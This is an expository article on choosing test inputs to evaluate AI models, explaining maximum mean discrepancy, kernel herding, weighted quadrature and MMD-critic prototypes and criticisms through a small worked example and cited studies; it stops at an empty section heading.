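# Selecting evaluation inputs to cover a model's behaviour: prototypes, criticisms and kernels

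## What it means for test inputs to cover a model's behaviour

To evaluate an AI model, an evaluator gives it inputs, scores the outputs and reports a summary, usually an average. The inputs may be exam questions, programming tasks or messages like those users send. A language model accepts any text, so nobody can run every input that matters. Producing each answer takes time, and grading it may take a human expert or a second model. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) write in *ProEval* that testing several models on large benchmarks can cost thousands of dollars and take days of computing. Evaluators therefore have to choose which inputs to run. Engineers who replace slow physical simulations with fast learned models have long faced the same choice, and part of the theory of choosing inputs comes from them.

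### Why an evaluation is a sample

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. Its score measures performance on those questions, but most people who read the score want to know how the model would perform on others. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which the US standards institute NIST published in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the benchmark's own questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has the larger margin of error because a different selection of questions would have given a different score. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

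Results on tested questions support inferences about untested ones only under certain conditions. One condition listed in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) is that the test data be independent of the model, so the model must not have been trained on the test questions. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) makes the stronger assumption that the questions were drawn at random from a much larger, unseen population. Ordinary statistical methods then apply, so if a model passes 72 of 100 independently drawn questions, the standard error (how far such a score typically strays from the population's average) is about 4.5 points.

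People mostly write benchmark questions or collect them from exams, rather than drawing them at random. The questions may also be related. DROP, a reading test, asks several questions about each passage, and when Miller accounted for this, the standard error for Anthropic's models rose from 0.44 to 1.34. An evaluator learns less from another question about a passage already tested than from a question about a new one, so the choice of inputs matters as well as their number. Fekhari, Iooss and colleagues (2022) wanted to test learned stand-ins for industrial simulations. In *Model predictivity assessment*, they warn that even a truly random sample may leave large areas of the input space unsampled if it has only a few points.

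### Pools, embeddings and kernels

The pool is the finite collection of candidate inputs, and the test set is the part of it that the evaluator runs, within a fixed budget. In *Coresets Before Score Sets*, for example, Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) work with a pool of more than 61,000 prompts from 35 benchmarks and budgets of 70 to 200 prompts. The target distribution is the mix of inputs the result should hold for, such as the real usage of a product. The pool need not have that mix. A pool assembled from published benchmarks may contain far more competition mathematics than a company's support desk receives. The target also need not follow frequency of use. Fekhari and colleagues define it as a weighting of how much accuracy matters in each region of the input space, and treat the known distribution of inputs as one reasonable choice.

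To compare inputs, a computer can represent each one as an embedding, which is a list of numbers. An embedding model learns to give texts with similar meanings nearby embeddings. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) represents each multiple-choice question as a list of 1,024 numbers. The list reflects the answer options as well as the question, so the same question has slightly different embeddings with four options and with ten. Yao and colleagues embed the correct answer along with the prompt. The choice of what to embed partly determines which inputs count as similar.

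A kernel is a function that takes two inputs and gives their similarity. The most familiar is the Gaussian kernel, which divides the distance between two embeddings by a setting called the bandwidth, squares the result, and raises e (about 2.718) to minus that power. With a bandwidth of 0.5, identical inputs have similarity 1, inputs at distance 0.5 have similarity e⁻¹, or about 0.37, and inputs at distance 1 have similarity of about 0.02. If the evaluator doubles the bandwidth to 1, the similarity at distance 0.5 rises from 0.37 to 0.78, even though the texts are unchanged. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) apply the same formula to accuracy scores instead of embeddings in *The Flaw of Averages*. Other authors also divide the exponent by two, which only rescales the bandwidth.

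A similarity function is a kernel if it is positive definite. This means that for any finite list of inputs, and any positive or negative weights on them, a weighted sum of their similarities is never negative. The sum covers every pair of inputs, including each input with itself, and multiplies each pair's similarity by both inputs' weights. This condition allows a kernel to yield distances between whole sets of inputs, since a squared distance cannot be negative. *Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2016) points out that extracting features with any function and then applying a kernel to them gives another kernel. An evaluator can therefore embed texts with any available model and apply a Gaussian kernel to the embeddings.

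In a small example, the pool has six inputs of kind A, three of kind B and one of kind C. On each run, the model passes an A input with probability 0.9 and a B input with probability 0.6, and it never passes the C input. The target distribution weights all ten inputs equally, so the true mean score is (6 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0) / 10 = 0.72. The kernel is 1 between inputs of the same kind and 0 between inputs of different kinds. Before testing, the evaluator knows the inputs and their similarities but not the pass probabilities.

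### Three senses of coverage

Covering a model's behaviour can mean matching the mix, where the test set has the same proportions as the target distribution. It can also mean nearness, where every input in the pool has a tested input close to it. A third meaning is behavioural coverage, where the evaluation has elicited every kind of behaviour the model can show. The example shows how these meanings differ.

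| Test set | Shares of A, B and C | Pool inputs with no tested input of their kind | Expected average score | Chance of seeing a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two A, one B | 67%, 33%, 0% | 1 | 0.80 | 51% |
| One of each kind | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0 | 0.50 | 100% |
| One A, one C | 50%, 0%, 50% | 3 | 0.45 | 100% |
| All ten | 60%, 30%, 10% | 0 | 0.72 | 100% |

With a budget of three, choosing two A inputs and one B input matches the target proportions most closely, but it leaves C without a near neighbour. Even an exact match can leave gaps if the pool contains kinds of input that the target distribution lacks. Choosing one input of each kind gives every input in the pool a near neighbour but gets the proportions badly wrong, and the expected score is 0.50 when the true score is 0.72.

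Running all ten inputs once satisfies both of these senses perfectly but does not guarantee behavioural coverage. The model fails an A input one time in ten, so the chance that all six A inputs pass and this behaviour goes unseen is 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent. Inputs can also cover the model's behaviours without satisfying either sense. If the evaluator distinguishes only passing and failing, one A input and one C input will show both behaviours nine times out of ten, even though B is untested and C has five times its proper share.

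An evaluator can check the mix and nearness of a test set before running the model, but not its behavioural coverage, because evaluators run the evaluation to find out which behaviours the model can show. In practice, they use mix and nearness as substitutes and hope that similar inputs produce similar behaviour.

The example fits that hope because its kernel groups exactly the inputs on which the model has the same chance of passing. Real models fit it less well. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered benchmark questions without changing the right answer, using typos, stray spaces and paraphrases, among other changes. Averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most damaging word-level change lowered accuracy by about 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5. The most damaging paraphrase lowered it by 0.4 and 5.7 points, respectively. A single type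 of alteration changed the relative ranking of models in 63 percent of cases. Some of this is noise, because each model answered each version only once and an answer may have flipped by chance. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning. Still, a typo barely changes what a question means, so drops of this size would be hard to predict from a kernel that measures meaning.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, looked for the cause of this sensitivity inside language models. They gave the models the same questions in different templates and measured the distance between the internal representations at each layer. In a three-billion-parameter Llama model, the distance grew from near 0 to about 70 across the layers, whereas an image classifier tends to pull members of a class together. The distances are not adjusted for vector length, so some of the growth may only reflect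 longer vectors in later layers. Forcing the distance to zero at a chosen layer made the model less sensitive to the template, which is better evidence of a cause than the growth is. The models were small and mostly old, so the finding may not hold for large ones.

Wording misleads in the opposite direction too. Uzunoğlu and colleagues built a question set in which each reference question has two paraphrases that test the same knowledge and two look-alikes that share most of its words but have different answers. A similarity measure based on wording would place the look-alikes close to the reference question and might place the paraphrases further away. The researchers propose measuring similarity by the model's predictions instead, which comes closer to measuring behaviour but requires running the model on the inputs first.

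### Estimating, ranking and finding failures

What a test set should provide depends on how the result will be used. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), recommends that evaluators settle the purpose first because it shapes every later decision. It recommends mean accuracy for measuring typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk.

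For an average score, proportions matter most, so the C input should get a tenth of the weight. An evaluator who has tested one input of each kind can correct the estimate by weighting the results 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which brings the expected score back to 0.72. Fekhari and colleagues found that they needed such weights because test points far from the training data tend to show the worst errors, so a plain average over them overstates the model's error. An average also hides variation, since no input in the pool has a pass probability of 0.72. Yao and colleagues warn that errors on separate capabilities can cancel, so that a test set gives an accurate overall score even though its scores for every capability are wrong.

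Ranking models does not require accurate score levels, because a set that underrates every model by the same amount still puts them in the right order. It does require inputs that separate the models. The network's guidance notes that benchmarks which are too easy or too hard do not help to compare models, and if every model fails C, then C adds nothing to a ranking. A good score estimate does not guarantee a good ranking, because even a small error can change the order of models with similar scores. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports a 25-question test that estimated models' scores on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, with a typical error of 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the correlation between the estimated and true rankings was only 0.73.

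C is the most valuable input in the pool for finding failures, where its proper share does not matter. Once the evaluator has seen it fail, another input like it would add little. Huang and colleagues' method predicts a model's score on each input from past results, then chooses inputs differently for each goal. To estimate the average score, it picks the input that would most reduce the remaining uncertainty about that average. This choice does not depend on the scores seen so far, so an evaluator can fix a whole batch in advance. To find failures, the method picks inputs where the predicted error is severe or the prediction is uncertain, so each new result can change what to test next.

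### Five views of the choice

One view is that the test set should match the pool's distribution. It selects prototypes, inputs that together resemble the pool, by minimising the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two sets computed from average kernel similarities. A second view adds criticisms, which are inputs from regions that the prototypes misrepresent. A witness function locates them by comparing an input's similarity to the pool with its similarity to the prototypes. Kim and colleagues proposed this pairing in 2016 to help people interpret data; *SAMOSA* (2025) recounts their reason, that real data are too untidy for representative examples alone. A third view is to spread the inputs out until every case in the pool, however rare, has a near neighbour in the test set. A fourth ignores the texts and selects inputs using a table of earlier models' scores on each one. The last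 is to sample at random and report the margin of error.

The most practical dispute among them is whether deliberate selection beats chance. In the example, a random draw of three inputs has exactly the right expected score, 0.72, but it leaves out C seven times in ten. That may be acceptable for estimating an average, but not for finding failures.

Researchers also disagree about whether to judge the similarity of inputs by models' past answers or by the inputs' text. Yao and colleagues object to using past answers because, for a new benchmark, someone must first collect them from every model. Using the text avoids this work, but the selection then depends entirely on the kernel. If the embedding placed C among the A inputs, the evaluator would see seven inputs of one kind, and a test set without C would look complete.

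The last dispute concerns inputs that a test set represents poorly. An evaluator can find them using only the texts and a kernel, but this doesn't show whether the model fails on them. In the example, the model always fails on the unusual input, C, because the numbers were chosen that way. If the model had always passed C and always failed one particular A input, a search for unusual inputs would have led the evaluator to C instead of the input that fails.

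## Matching the pool with prototypes and kernel herding

A test set with the same mix of inputs as the target distribution gives roughly the right average score as long as similar inputs receive similar scores, even if the evaluator doesn't know which inputs are hard. It also works for other averages over the same runs, such as answer length or the share of requests the model refuses, and for every model the evaluator runs on it.

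A random sample also has the right mix, but only on average over many draws. In *Super-Samples from Kernel Herding*, Chen, Welling and Smola (2012) drew 20 random points from a two-dimensional distribution with 20 clusters. Some clusters got too many points, and others got few or none. When they chose 20 points with kernel herding, explained below, the points were spread much more evenly across the distribution.

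The evaluator can choose inputs that match the pool's mix before running any model, so the results cannot bias the choice, as Fekhari and colleagues note. The main methods also add inputs one at a time, so an evaluator can stop once the estimate is accurate enough or continue if budget remains.

In what follows, the pool has the same mix as the target distribution, as in the example. If the two differ, the evaluator can weight the pool's inputs to match the target's mix and use weighted averages in the formulas.

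### Maximum mean discrepancy

Real prompts do not come sorted into kinds, so an evaluator cannot compare the share of each kind in the pool and in the test set. A kernel allows the two sets to be compared without sorting. Because it is positive definite, it implicitly assigns every input a list of numbers, called a feature vector, such that the similarity of two inputs is the inner product of their vectors (the sum of the products of matching entries). In the example, every A input has the vector (1, 0, 0), every B input has (0, 1, 0) and the C input has (0, 0, 1). Feature vectors are different from embeddings. A Gaussian kernel takes embeddings as input, and its feature vectors are infinitely long.

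The average feature vector of the pool is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). For a test set of two A inputs and one B input, it is (0.67, 0.33, 0). The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the straight-line distance between these two averages, which are lists of proportions under the example's kernel. With a Gaussian kernel, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

Nobody has to write out the vectors, because the squared distance expands into average similarities:

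MMD² = (average similarity within the pool) − 2 × (average similarity between pool and test set) + (average similarity within the test set)

Each average covers all pairs, including each input paired with itself. For two A inputs and one B input, the squared MMD is 0.46 − 1.00 + 0.556, or about 0.0156, so the MMD is about 0.125.

The average similarity within the pool is 0.46 whichever inputs the evaluator chooses. Jitkrittum (2017), in the lecture slides *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, calls the other two parts of the squared MMD relevance and redundancy. Relevance is twice the average similarity between the pool and the test set, so it is high when the chosen inputs resemble much of the pool. Redundancy is the average similarity within the test set, so it is high when the chosen inputs resemble one another. An evaluator who maximized only relevance would choose three A inputs,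 which have a relevance of 1.2. But their redundancy would be 1, and the squared MMD would be 0.26, about 17 times that of the set with a B input.

### From a small discrepancy to an accurate score

A small MMD is useful only if it makes the estimated score more accurate. Suppose that the model's expected score on any input is the inner product of the input's feature vector with some fixed vector w. In the example, w is the list of pass probabilities, (0.9, 0.6, 0). The mean score over the pool is then the inner product of w with the pool's average vector, which is 0.54 + 0.18 + 0 = 0.72. The mean over the test set is 0.60 + 0.20 + 0 = 0.80. The error is the difference between these two means, which equals the inner product of w with the difference between the two average vectors.

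By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an inner product is never larger in size than the product of the two vectors' lengths. The length of the difference between the averages is the MMD. The length of w (the shortest one, if several would do) is called the norm of the score function. Therefore:

error in the mean score ≤ norm of the score function × MMD

Chen and colleagues give this inequality and trace it to numerical integration, where it is called the Koksma–Hlawka inequality. In the example, the norm is √(0.9² + 0.6² + 0²), or 1.08, and the MMD is 0.125. The bound is their product, 0.135, and the actual error of 0.08 is below it.

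Some of the slack comes from the overall level of the scores. If the evaluator subtracts 0.5 from every score, both means fall equally and the error is still 0.08, but the norm drops to 0.65 and the bound to 0.081. The error depends on how much scores differ between dissimilar inputs, so a model that scored 0.9 on everything would give no error.

The bound applies to expected scores. Running each of the three inputs once adds random variation to the average, with a standard deviation of about 0.22, far more than the error from choosing those inputs. An evaluator also cannot calculate the norm in advance, because it depends on the pass probabilities that the evaluation is meant to estimate. The inequality is therefore a reason to prefer the set with the smaller MMD, but it does not give a margin of error for the score.

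The bound also requires the score function to lie in the kernel's function space, which contains the functions that some w can reproduce. In the example, all six A inputs have the same feature vector, so every function in the space gives them the same score. Suppose instead that the model always passes three of the A inputs and passes the other three with probability 0.8. The true mean is still 0.72 and the MMD is still 0.125. But if the test set contains two of the easy A inputs, its expected score is (1 + 1 + 0.6) / 3, or 0.867. The error is 0.147, which is larger than the supposed bound. Even a set with an MMD of zero could give the wrong mean, because the kernel does not distinguish easy A inputs from hard ones.

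A Gaussian kernel fails less abruptly. If all the inputs in a finite pool have different embeddings, its function space contains every pattern of scores over the pool, but patterns that give very different scores to similar inputs have very large norms. If two inputs have a similarity of 0.99 and the model always passes one and always fails the other, that pair alone makes the norm at least 7.1. With an MMD of 0.125, the bound is then at least 0.89, which is almost useless for a score between 0 and 1. The typos in *Brittlebench*, which changed the models' answers without changing the meaning of the questions, may well produce such pairs.

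Huszár and Duvenaud (2012), in *Optimally-Weighted Herding is Bayesian Quadrature*, warn that MMD-based methods gain speed on functions inside the kernel's function space by sacrificing performance on functions outside it, for which the estimate may not converge. With a Gaussian kernel, the estimate does converge for a much wider class of bounded functions, though perhaps more slowly. When they tested functions with narrow bumps and ridges that their kernel could not represent well, the methods kept roughly the same order of accuracy. This is mildly encouraging, but their functions varied smoothly over a plane, and a language model's scores may not vary smoothly over anything an embedding captures.

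### Choosing prototypes one at a time

A pool of thousands of prompts has too many possible test sets to compare them all, so Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!*, proposed a greedy method called MMD-critic. It starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the remaining input that gives the lowest squared MMD, until it has used the budget. The chosen inputs are the prototypes. For kernels that meet certain conditions, there is a guaranteed limit to how far the greedy set can fall short of the best one. MMD-critic then looks for criticisms in a separate step.

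In the example, the greedy method picks A, then B, then another A:

| Pick | Squared MMD if A is added | If B is added | If C is added | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.26 | 0.86 | 1.26 | A |
| Second | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.26 | B |
| Third | 0.0156 | 0.2156 | 0.1267 | A |

A second A input would leave the set's proportions unchanged, so the squared MMD would stay at 0.26. Adding B instead lowers it to 0.06, and the third pick lowers it to 0.0156, the lowest value any set of three can reach. With four inputs, the lowest possible value rises to 0.035, because quarters cannot approximate 60, 30 and 10 percent as well as thirds can. An evaluator with a small budget should therefore check the MMD at each set size and may do better to stop early.

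Kernel herding uses nearly the same rule, based on a running tally. The tally starts as the pool's average feature vector. In each round, the method picks the input whose vector has the largest inner product with the tally, then subtracts that vector from the tally and adds the pool's average. In the example, the tally starts at (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), so the method picks A, and the tally becomes (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). It picks B next, which gives (0.8, −0.1, 0.3), and then A, which gives (0.4, 0.2, 0.4).

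At this point A and C are tied. C's entry grows by 0.1 every round until the method picks it. Depending on how ties are broken, C enters the set between the fourth pick and the seventh, and after ten picks the test set has exactly the pool's proportions. A matching method therefore reaches rare inputs, but only when the budget is large enough for their share to come to about one input. With a budget of 100, it would probably still miss a kind that makes up one in a thousand of the pool.

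Chen and colleagues show that this tally method is the same as greedily minimising MMD if every input has the same similarity to itself, as with a Gaussian kernel. Fekhari and colleagues use a slightly different rule, which compares an input's average similarity to the pool with its average similarity to the inputs already chosen. This rule follows the slope of the squared MMD instead of calculating its value after each possible addition. In the example, it would pick A and B as before, but A and C would then tie for the third pick. So when the test set is very small, whether it includes a rare input can depend on a detail of the algorithm.

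### Prototypes of handwritten digits

Kim and colleagues tested MMD-critic's prototypes on USPS, a collection of images of handwritten digits. They selected prototypes by comparing raw pixels and then gave each test image the label of its nearest prototype, so more representative prototypes should produce fewer wrong labels. The plot in Jitkrittum's slides shows the error rate for up to about 4,000 prototypes. This rate was similar to or lower than those of K-medoids, which picks central members of clusters, and a prototype-selection method that Bien and Tibshirani published in 2011. MMD-critic was particularly good at choosing the first few prototypes, which matter most when only a few can be used.

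The researchers tried two kernels. The global kernel was a Gaussian kernel on the pixels. The local kernel used the same formula but set the similarity to zero for any two images with different labels, so a 4 and a 9 never counted as similar, however alike they looked. If the local kernel also had the labels of the test images, it would achieve perfect accuracy, because no image would count as similar to a prototype of the wrong digit. The researchers therefore used the local kernel only to select prototypes, and used the global kernel to compare the test images with them.

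The global kernel did slightly better, so the labels brought no benefit here. This is convenient for evaluators, who have no pass or fail labels before they run the model. But the experiment is only indirect evidence about evaluation, because labelling an image correctly depends mainly on having a prototype of the right digit nearby. Whether the prototypes have the same proportions as the full collection makes little difference.

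### How fast the error falls

With random sampling, the typical error falls in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of inputs, so an evaluator needs four times as many inputs to halve it. Chen and colleagues proved that under certain conditions the MMD of a herded set falls at least as fast as 1/T. The bound on the error in the mean score falls with it, so doubling the number of inputs halves the bound. At that rate, 100 herded inputs could estimate the mean score about as accurately as 10,000 random ones, although the researchers admit that this is "a little optimistic" in practice.

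The method converges quickly because the tally stays short. After T rounds, the tally equals its starting value plus T times the difference between the pool's average vector and the test set's. If the tally's length stays below some fixed limit, that difference must shrink in proportion to 1/T. Whenever the tally becomes long in some direction, the method can pick an input whose vector lies further in that direction than the average, and subtracting that vector shortens the tally again. Random sampling doesn't correct itself this way. After drawing too many A inputs, it is just as likely to draw another, or only slightly less likely if it never draws an input twice.

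In the example, a random draw of three different inputs has an average squared MMD of 0.14, nine times that of the greedy set. Its score is right on average, but a single draw is typically off by 0.14, compared with 0.08 for the greedy set. The greedy set's error has the same size and direction every time because the set never contains C.

Chen and colleagues also used herding to estimate the averages of four functions on a five-dimensional mixture of 100 clusters. Herding had much smaller errors than random sampling with the same number of points, and its errors fell at close to the predicted rate. In another test, they herded from a pool of 100,000 random points instead of the distribution itself. The herded set kept getting closer to the pool, but its error relative to the true distribution levelled off at the pool's own error. So if an evaluator's pool is a sample of user messages, no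 selection from it can remove the error introduced by collecting it.

The proof requires the feature vectors to have limited length, which is always true of a Gaussian kernel. It also requires the pool's average vector to lie inside the region formed by all possible averages of feature vectors, with some room on every side. In the example, that region is a triangle with corners A, B and C, and the pool's average is well inside it. *Generalized Coverage for More Robust Low-Budget Active Learning* (2024), which is about choosing examples to label for training, describes the second requirement as mild and typically satisfied unless all the inputs are concentrated at a single point.

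Huszár and Duvenaud are more cautious, citing a 2012 result by Bach and colleagues that the fast rate is not guaranteed if the feature vectors have infinitely many dimensions, as they do for a Gaussian kernel. They put herding's rate somewhere between 1/√T and 1/T. A finite pool formally avoids the problem, since its feature vectors span only finitely many dimensions and their average always lies some distance inside their convex hull. But that distance may be tiny, and the guarantee then becomes useful only at test-set sizes beyond any realistic budget.

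Suppose that every input in a pool of n has similarity 1 to itself and 0 to all others. Every set of T different inputs then has the same squared MMD, 1/T − 1/n, so herding does exactly as well as a random draw. Herding improves on random sampling only to the extent that the kernel assigns high similarity to inputs that can stand in for one another, so its gain on a language-model benchmark has to be measured by experiment.

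### Weighting the chosen inputs

Herding counts every chosen input equally, which limits a small set to coarse proportions. Bayesian quadrature, an older method for estimating averages, avoids this by weighting each input separately. It treats the unknown score function as a draw from a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. The kernel gives the covariance between the scores on any two inputs. Once the evaluator has scores for the test set, the process predicts a score for every other input, and the average prediction is the estimate.

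This average is a weighted sum of the observed scores. The weights come from listing each tested input's average similarity to the pool and multiplying that list by the inverse of the matrix of similarities among the tested inputs. The list gives more weight to inputs that resemble much of the pool, and the inverse reduces the weight of inputs that resemble one another. Huszár and Duvenaud proved that the variance left in the estimate equals the squared MMD between the pool and the weighted test set. For a given test set, these weights also minimize the worst-case error over all score functions of a given norm.

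In their experiment, which used the same 20-cluster distribution as Chen and colleagues, eight weighted points had the same MMD as 20 equally weighted herded ones. With small sets, most of the gain came from weighting the herded points, but with larger sets, choosing the points with the weights in mind also helped. Some weights are negative, and they need not add up to 1 (in one set of 100 points, they added up to 0.93). Gurumoorthy et al. (2017), in *ProtoDash*, extended MMD-critic with weights that cannot be negative, so that each prototype's weight indicates its importance. Calculating quadrature weights takes more computing than herding, but usually far less than running and grading a language model.

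For the greedy set in the example, the quadrature weights are 0.3 on each A input and 0.3 on B, which gives A and B their proper shares of the pool. The weights add up to only 0.9, so the missing tenth counts as a score of zero. The estimate is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.72, which equals the true mean only because the model scores zero on C. If the model always passed C, the true mean would be 0.82 and the estimate would still be 0.72.

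If the evaluator requires the weights to add up to 1, the best weights are 0.65 on A and 0.35 on B. They give an estimate of 0.795, hardly better than the unweighted 0.80. Weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on the three kinds would bring the MMD to zero, but the test set has no C input to weight. Weighting can only correct the proportions of the kinds that an evaluator has tested.

### Testing a model with known training points

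Two studies used these tools to validate learned models, though the models were stand-ins for physical simulations. In *Validation design I*, Pronzato and Rendas (2021) asked where to test a predictor with known training points in order to estimate its mean squared error. They modelled the function that the predictor approximates as a Gaussian process. The predictor reproduces its training data exactly, so its error is zero at the training points, and the variance of the error grows with distance from them.

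With a single training point and a starting variance of 1, the variance at a location falls to 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the value there and the value at the training point. The variance is 0.19 at a nearby location where r is 0.9, and 0.99 at a distant one where r is 0.1.

The method estimates an average of squared errors, so it needs a kernel for squared errors. If K(x, x′) is the covariance of the errors at two points, the new kernel is 2K(x, x′)² + K(x, x)K(x′, x′). Pronzato and Rendas showed that the expected squared gap between the estimated and the true mean squared error is the squared MMD under this kernel. Test points can therefore again be chosen by minimising MMD, and the best weights follow from the same kind of formula as in Bayesian quadrature.

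The weights correct for the bias from test points that lie far from the training data. If the test points' errors are nearly uncorrelated, each of m points has a weight of about 1/(m + 2) times the ratio of the average error variance to the variance at that point. A point in the middle of a large gap, where the variance is twice the average, gets about half the weight of a point with average variance.

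To test the method, Pronzato and Rendas generated 100 random polynomials for each number of input dimensions from 2 to 10. They trained a predictor on 100 points of each polynomial and estimated its error from 50 others. Weighted herded points gave clearly the most accurate estimates. Without weights, herded points and points from an evenly spread sequence both overestimated the error, because they tend to fall into the gaps between training points. Unweighted random points had little bias, but their estimates varied widely. Leave-one-out cross-validation, which trains on all points but one and tests on the one left out, strongly overestimated the error. All three kinds of test set underestimated the error when weighted, so the weights overcorrected somewhat.

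Fekhari and colleagues used the same weights to estimate predictivity, which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the outputs. A perfect predictor has a predictivity of 1, and one that always predicts the mean has a predictivity of 0. They trained models of three known functions, two with two inputs and one with eight, on 5 to 100 points. They then compared estimates from test sets of 4 to 50 points with a reference value computed from a million random points. Two methods based on MMD, kernel herding and the related support points method, generally approached the reference with fewer points than a method that only spreads points out. The weights improved herding further but made little difference to support points. Herding clearly failed in one case, the best model of the second function, which the researchers describe as pathological and do not fully explain.

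Their industrial case was CATHARE2, a program that simulates the cooling of a nuclear reactor. The program takes about 20 minutes to calculate the peak temperature of the fuel cladding in one loss-of-coolant accident. The researchers had 1,000 completed runs and reduced the 53 inputs to the 10 most influential. They split the runs into training and test sets, with between 10 and 90 percent of the runs in the test set, and compared herding with 1,000 random splits at each ratio. When the test set held 10 to 30 percent of the runs, the random splits fell into two groups, and the lower group came from unlucky test sets that made the model look poor. The weighted estimate from a single herded split was close to the median of the random splits and required a small fraction of the computation. Nobody knows the model's true predictivity in this case, so the result shows agreement with the standard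 method but not necessarily accuracy.

Fekhari and colleagues read Pronzato and Rendas's earlier study as showing that the exact choice of test points has little effect compared with the weights, provided that the points fill the holes in the training data. Pronzato and Rendas themselves consider placement more important than that. In their tests, the weights greatly improved the estimates from herded points, but weighted herded points still did better than weighted random ones.

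For both teams, the holes are gaps between known training points. Evaluators of language models seldom know the training data, so they cannot work out where the gaps are or how much larger to expect the errors there to be. The first study also assumes that the model makes no errors on its training data. Fekhari and colleagues extend the method to models that do, but their calculation needs the error at every training point. Evaluators of language models can still compute ordinary quadrature weights, which require only the pool, the test set and a kernel. Those weights correct a lopsided mix of test inputs, but not for inputs that are harder than their neighbours because they lie far from anything in the training data.

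## Adding criticisms, the inputs that prototypes represent poorly

Prototypes resemble most of the pool, so someone who sees only them gets an oversimplified picture of it. In the example, the two A inputs and one B input don't show that C exists. Kim and colleagues consider prototypes alone "rarely sufficient" for complex data. In their slides for a talk on MMD-critic, they draw on psychology to explain that people use examples to make complex decisions but tend to over-generalize from them. A summary should therefore show the minorities in the data as well as the majorities, and criticisms are meant to supply the minorities.

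When the researchers ran MMD-critic on photographs of two dog breeds, the criticisms included a black-and-white picture, dogs in motion and dogs in costumes. They describe the costumed dogs as unusual but potentially frequent. A support chatbot's users might likewise send messages that mix two languages or consist mostly of a pasted error log. A small test set that matches the pool could omit all of these messages.

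### Deriving the witness function

To find criticisms, an evaluator needs to know how badly the prototypes misrepresent the region around each input. The witness function provides this information. It is the score function with a norm of 1 that has the largest error in the mean score. That error equals the MMD, and the function's vector w points in the same direction as the difference between the average feature vectors of the pool and the test set.

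The value of the witness function at an input is the inner product of the input's feature vector with that difference. Since inner products of feature vectors are similarities, this gives:

witness at x = (average similarity of x to the pool) − (average similarity of x to the chosen set)

The formula omits division by the MMD, which would scale every value by the same factor. Szabó (2017) goes through the same derivation in the slides *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!* Evaluators can also replace the pool with a log of real usage.

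With prototypes A, A and B, the witness is 0.6 − 0.667 = −0.067 at A, 0.3 − 0.333 = −0.033 at B and 0.1 − 0 = +0.1 at C. The value at C is the largest in absolute value, so C is the criticism. The test set would give the largest error for a model whose scores follow the same pattern as these values, with the score on C very different from the scores on A and B. The model in the example is close to this worst case, which is why the bound of 0.081 was so close to the actual error of 0.08 once the evaluator had subtracted 0.5 from every score.

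Lloyd and Ghahramani (2015), in *Statistical Model Criticism using Kernel Two Sample Tests*, introduced the witness function as a tool for model criticism, which looks for aspects of the data that a fitted statistical model gets wrong. They drew samples from the model and used the witness function to find where the samples and the real data differed most. Kim and colleagues replaced the model's samples with the prototypes.

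In one test, Lloyd and Ghahramani used restricted Boltzmann machines, an early type of neural network that can generate images. Their images of handwritten digits looked convincing, and systematic faults were hard to spot by eye. The researchers trained 1,500 networks from different random starts, took an image from each and compared the images with real ones, digit by digit. Using the witness function, they found repeated mistakes, such as drawing a 0 instead of a 7. A deeper type of network made almost none of these mistakes, but some of the digits it over-produced had strokes that faded in and out.

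### Choosing several criticisms

An evaluator will usually want more than one criticism. Ranking inputs by the size of the witness could give a list of near-duplicates, because similar inputs have similar witness values. Kim and colleagues therefore choose criticisms from outside the prototypes by maximizing a sum of two terms, which Jitkrittum sets out:

(sum of the absolute witness values at the criticisms) + log det K

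K is the matrix of similarities among the criticisms, and det K is its determinant, which falls towards zero as the criticisms become more alike. For two criticisms with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s². When s is 0, the natural logarithm of the determinant is 0, so there is no penalty. The logarithm is −0.29 at a similarity of 0.5 and −3.9 at 0.99. At a similarity of 1, where the kernel does not distinguish the two inputs, it is minus infinity, so the method never picks both.

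With prototypes A, A and B, a greedy search picks C first, then an A input and then a B input, with absolute witness values of 0.1, 0.067 and 0.033. It cannot pick a fourth because that would repeat a kind. The method makes the second and third picks only because someone asked for three criticisms. They are of little use to an evaluator, since the test set already slightly over-represents A and B.

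The two terms are also on different scales. With a Gaussian kernel, the absolute value of the witness never exceeds 1 and is usually far smaller, but the penalty for similarity has no limit. Suppose two inputs in an untested region each have a witness value of 0.1 and a similarity of 0.5. Once the method has picked one, adding the other would raise the sum by 0.1 but incur a penalty of 0.29. An input with a witness value of zero, from a region that the prototypes represent perfectly, would score higher as the second pick if it were unlike the first.

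Jitkrittum asks what would happen without the determinant term. An evaluator can test this on a given pool, or give the term a small weight so that it discourages near-duplicates without outweighing the witness function. The term also weakens the guarantee for greedy search. Szabó gives the standard result that a greedy set achieves at least 63 percent of the best possible value. Among other conditions, this result requires that adding an input never lowers the objective, which can happen when the determinant term is included.

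### Too many tests or too few

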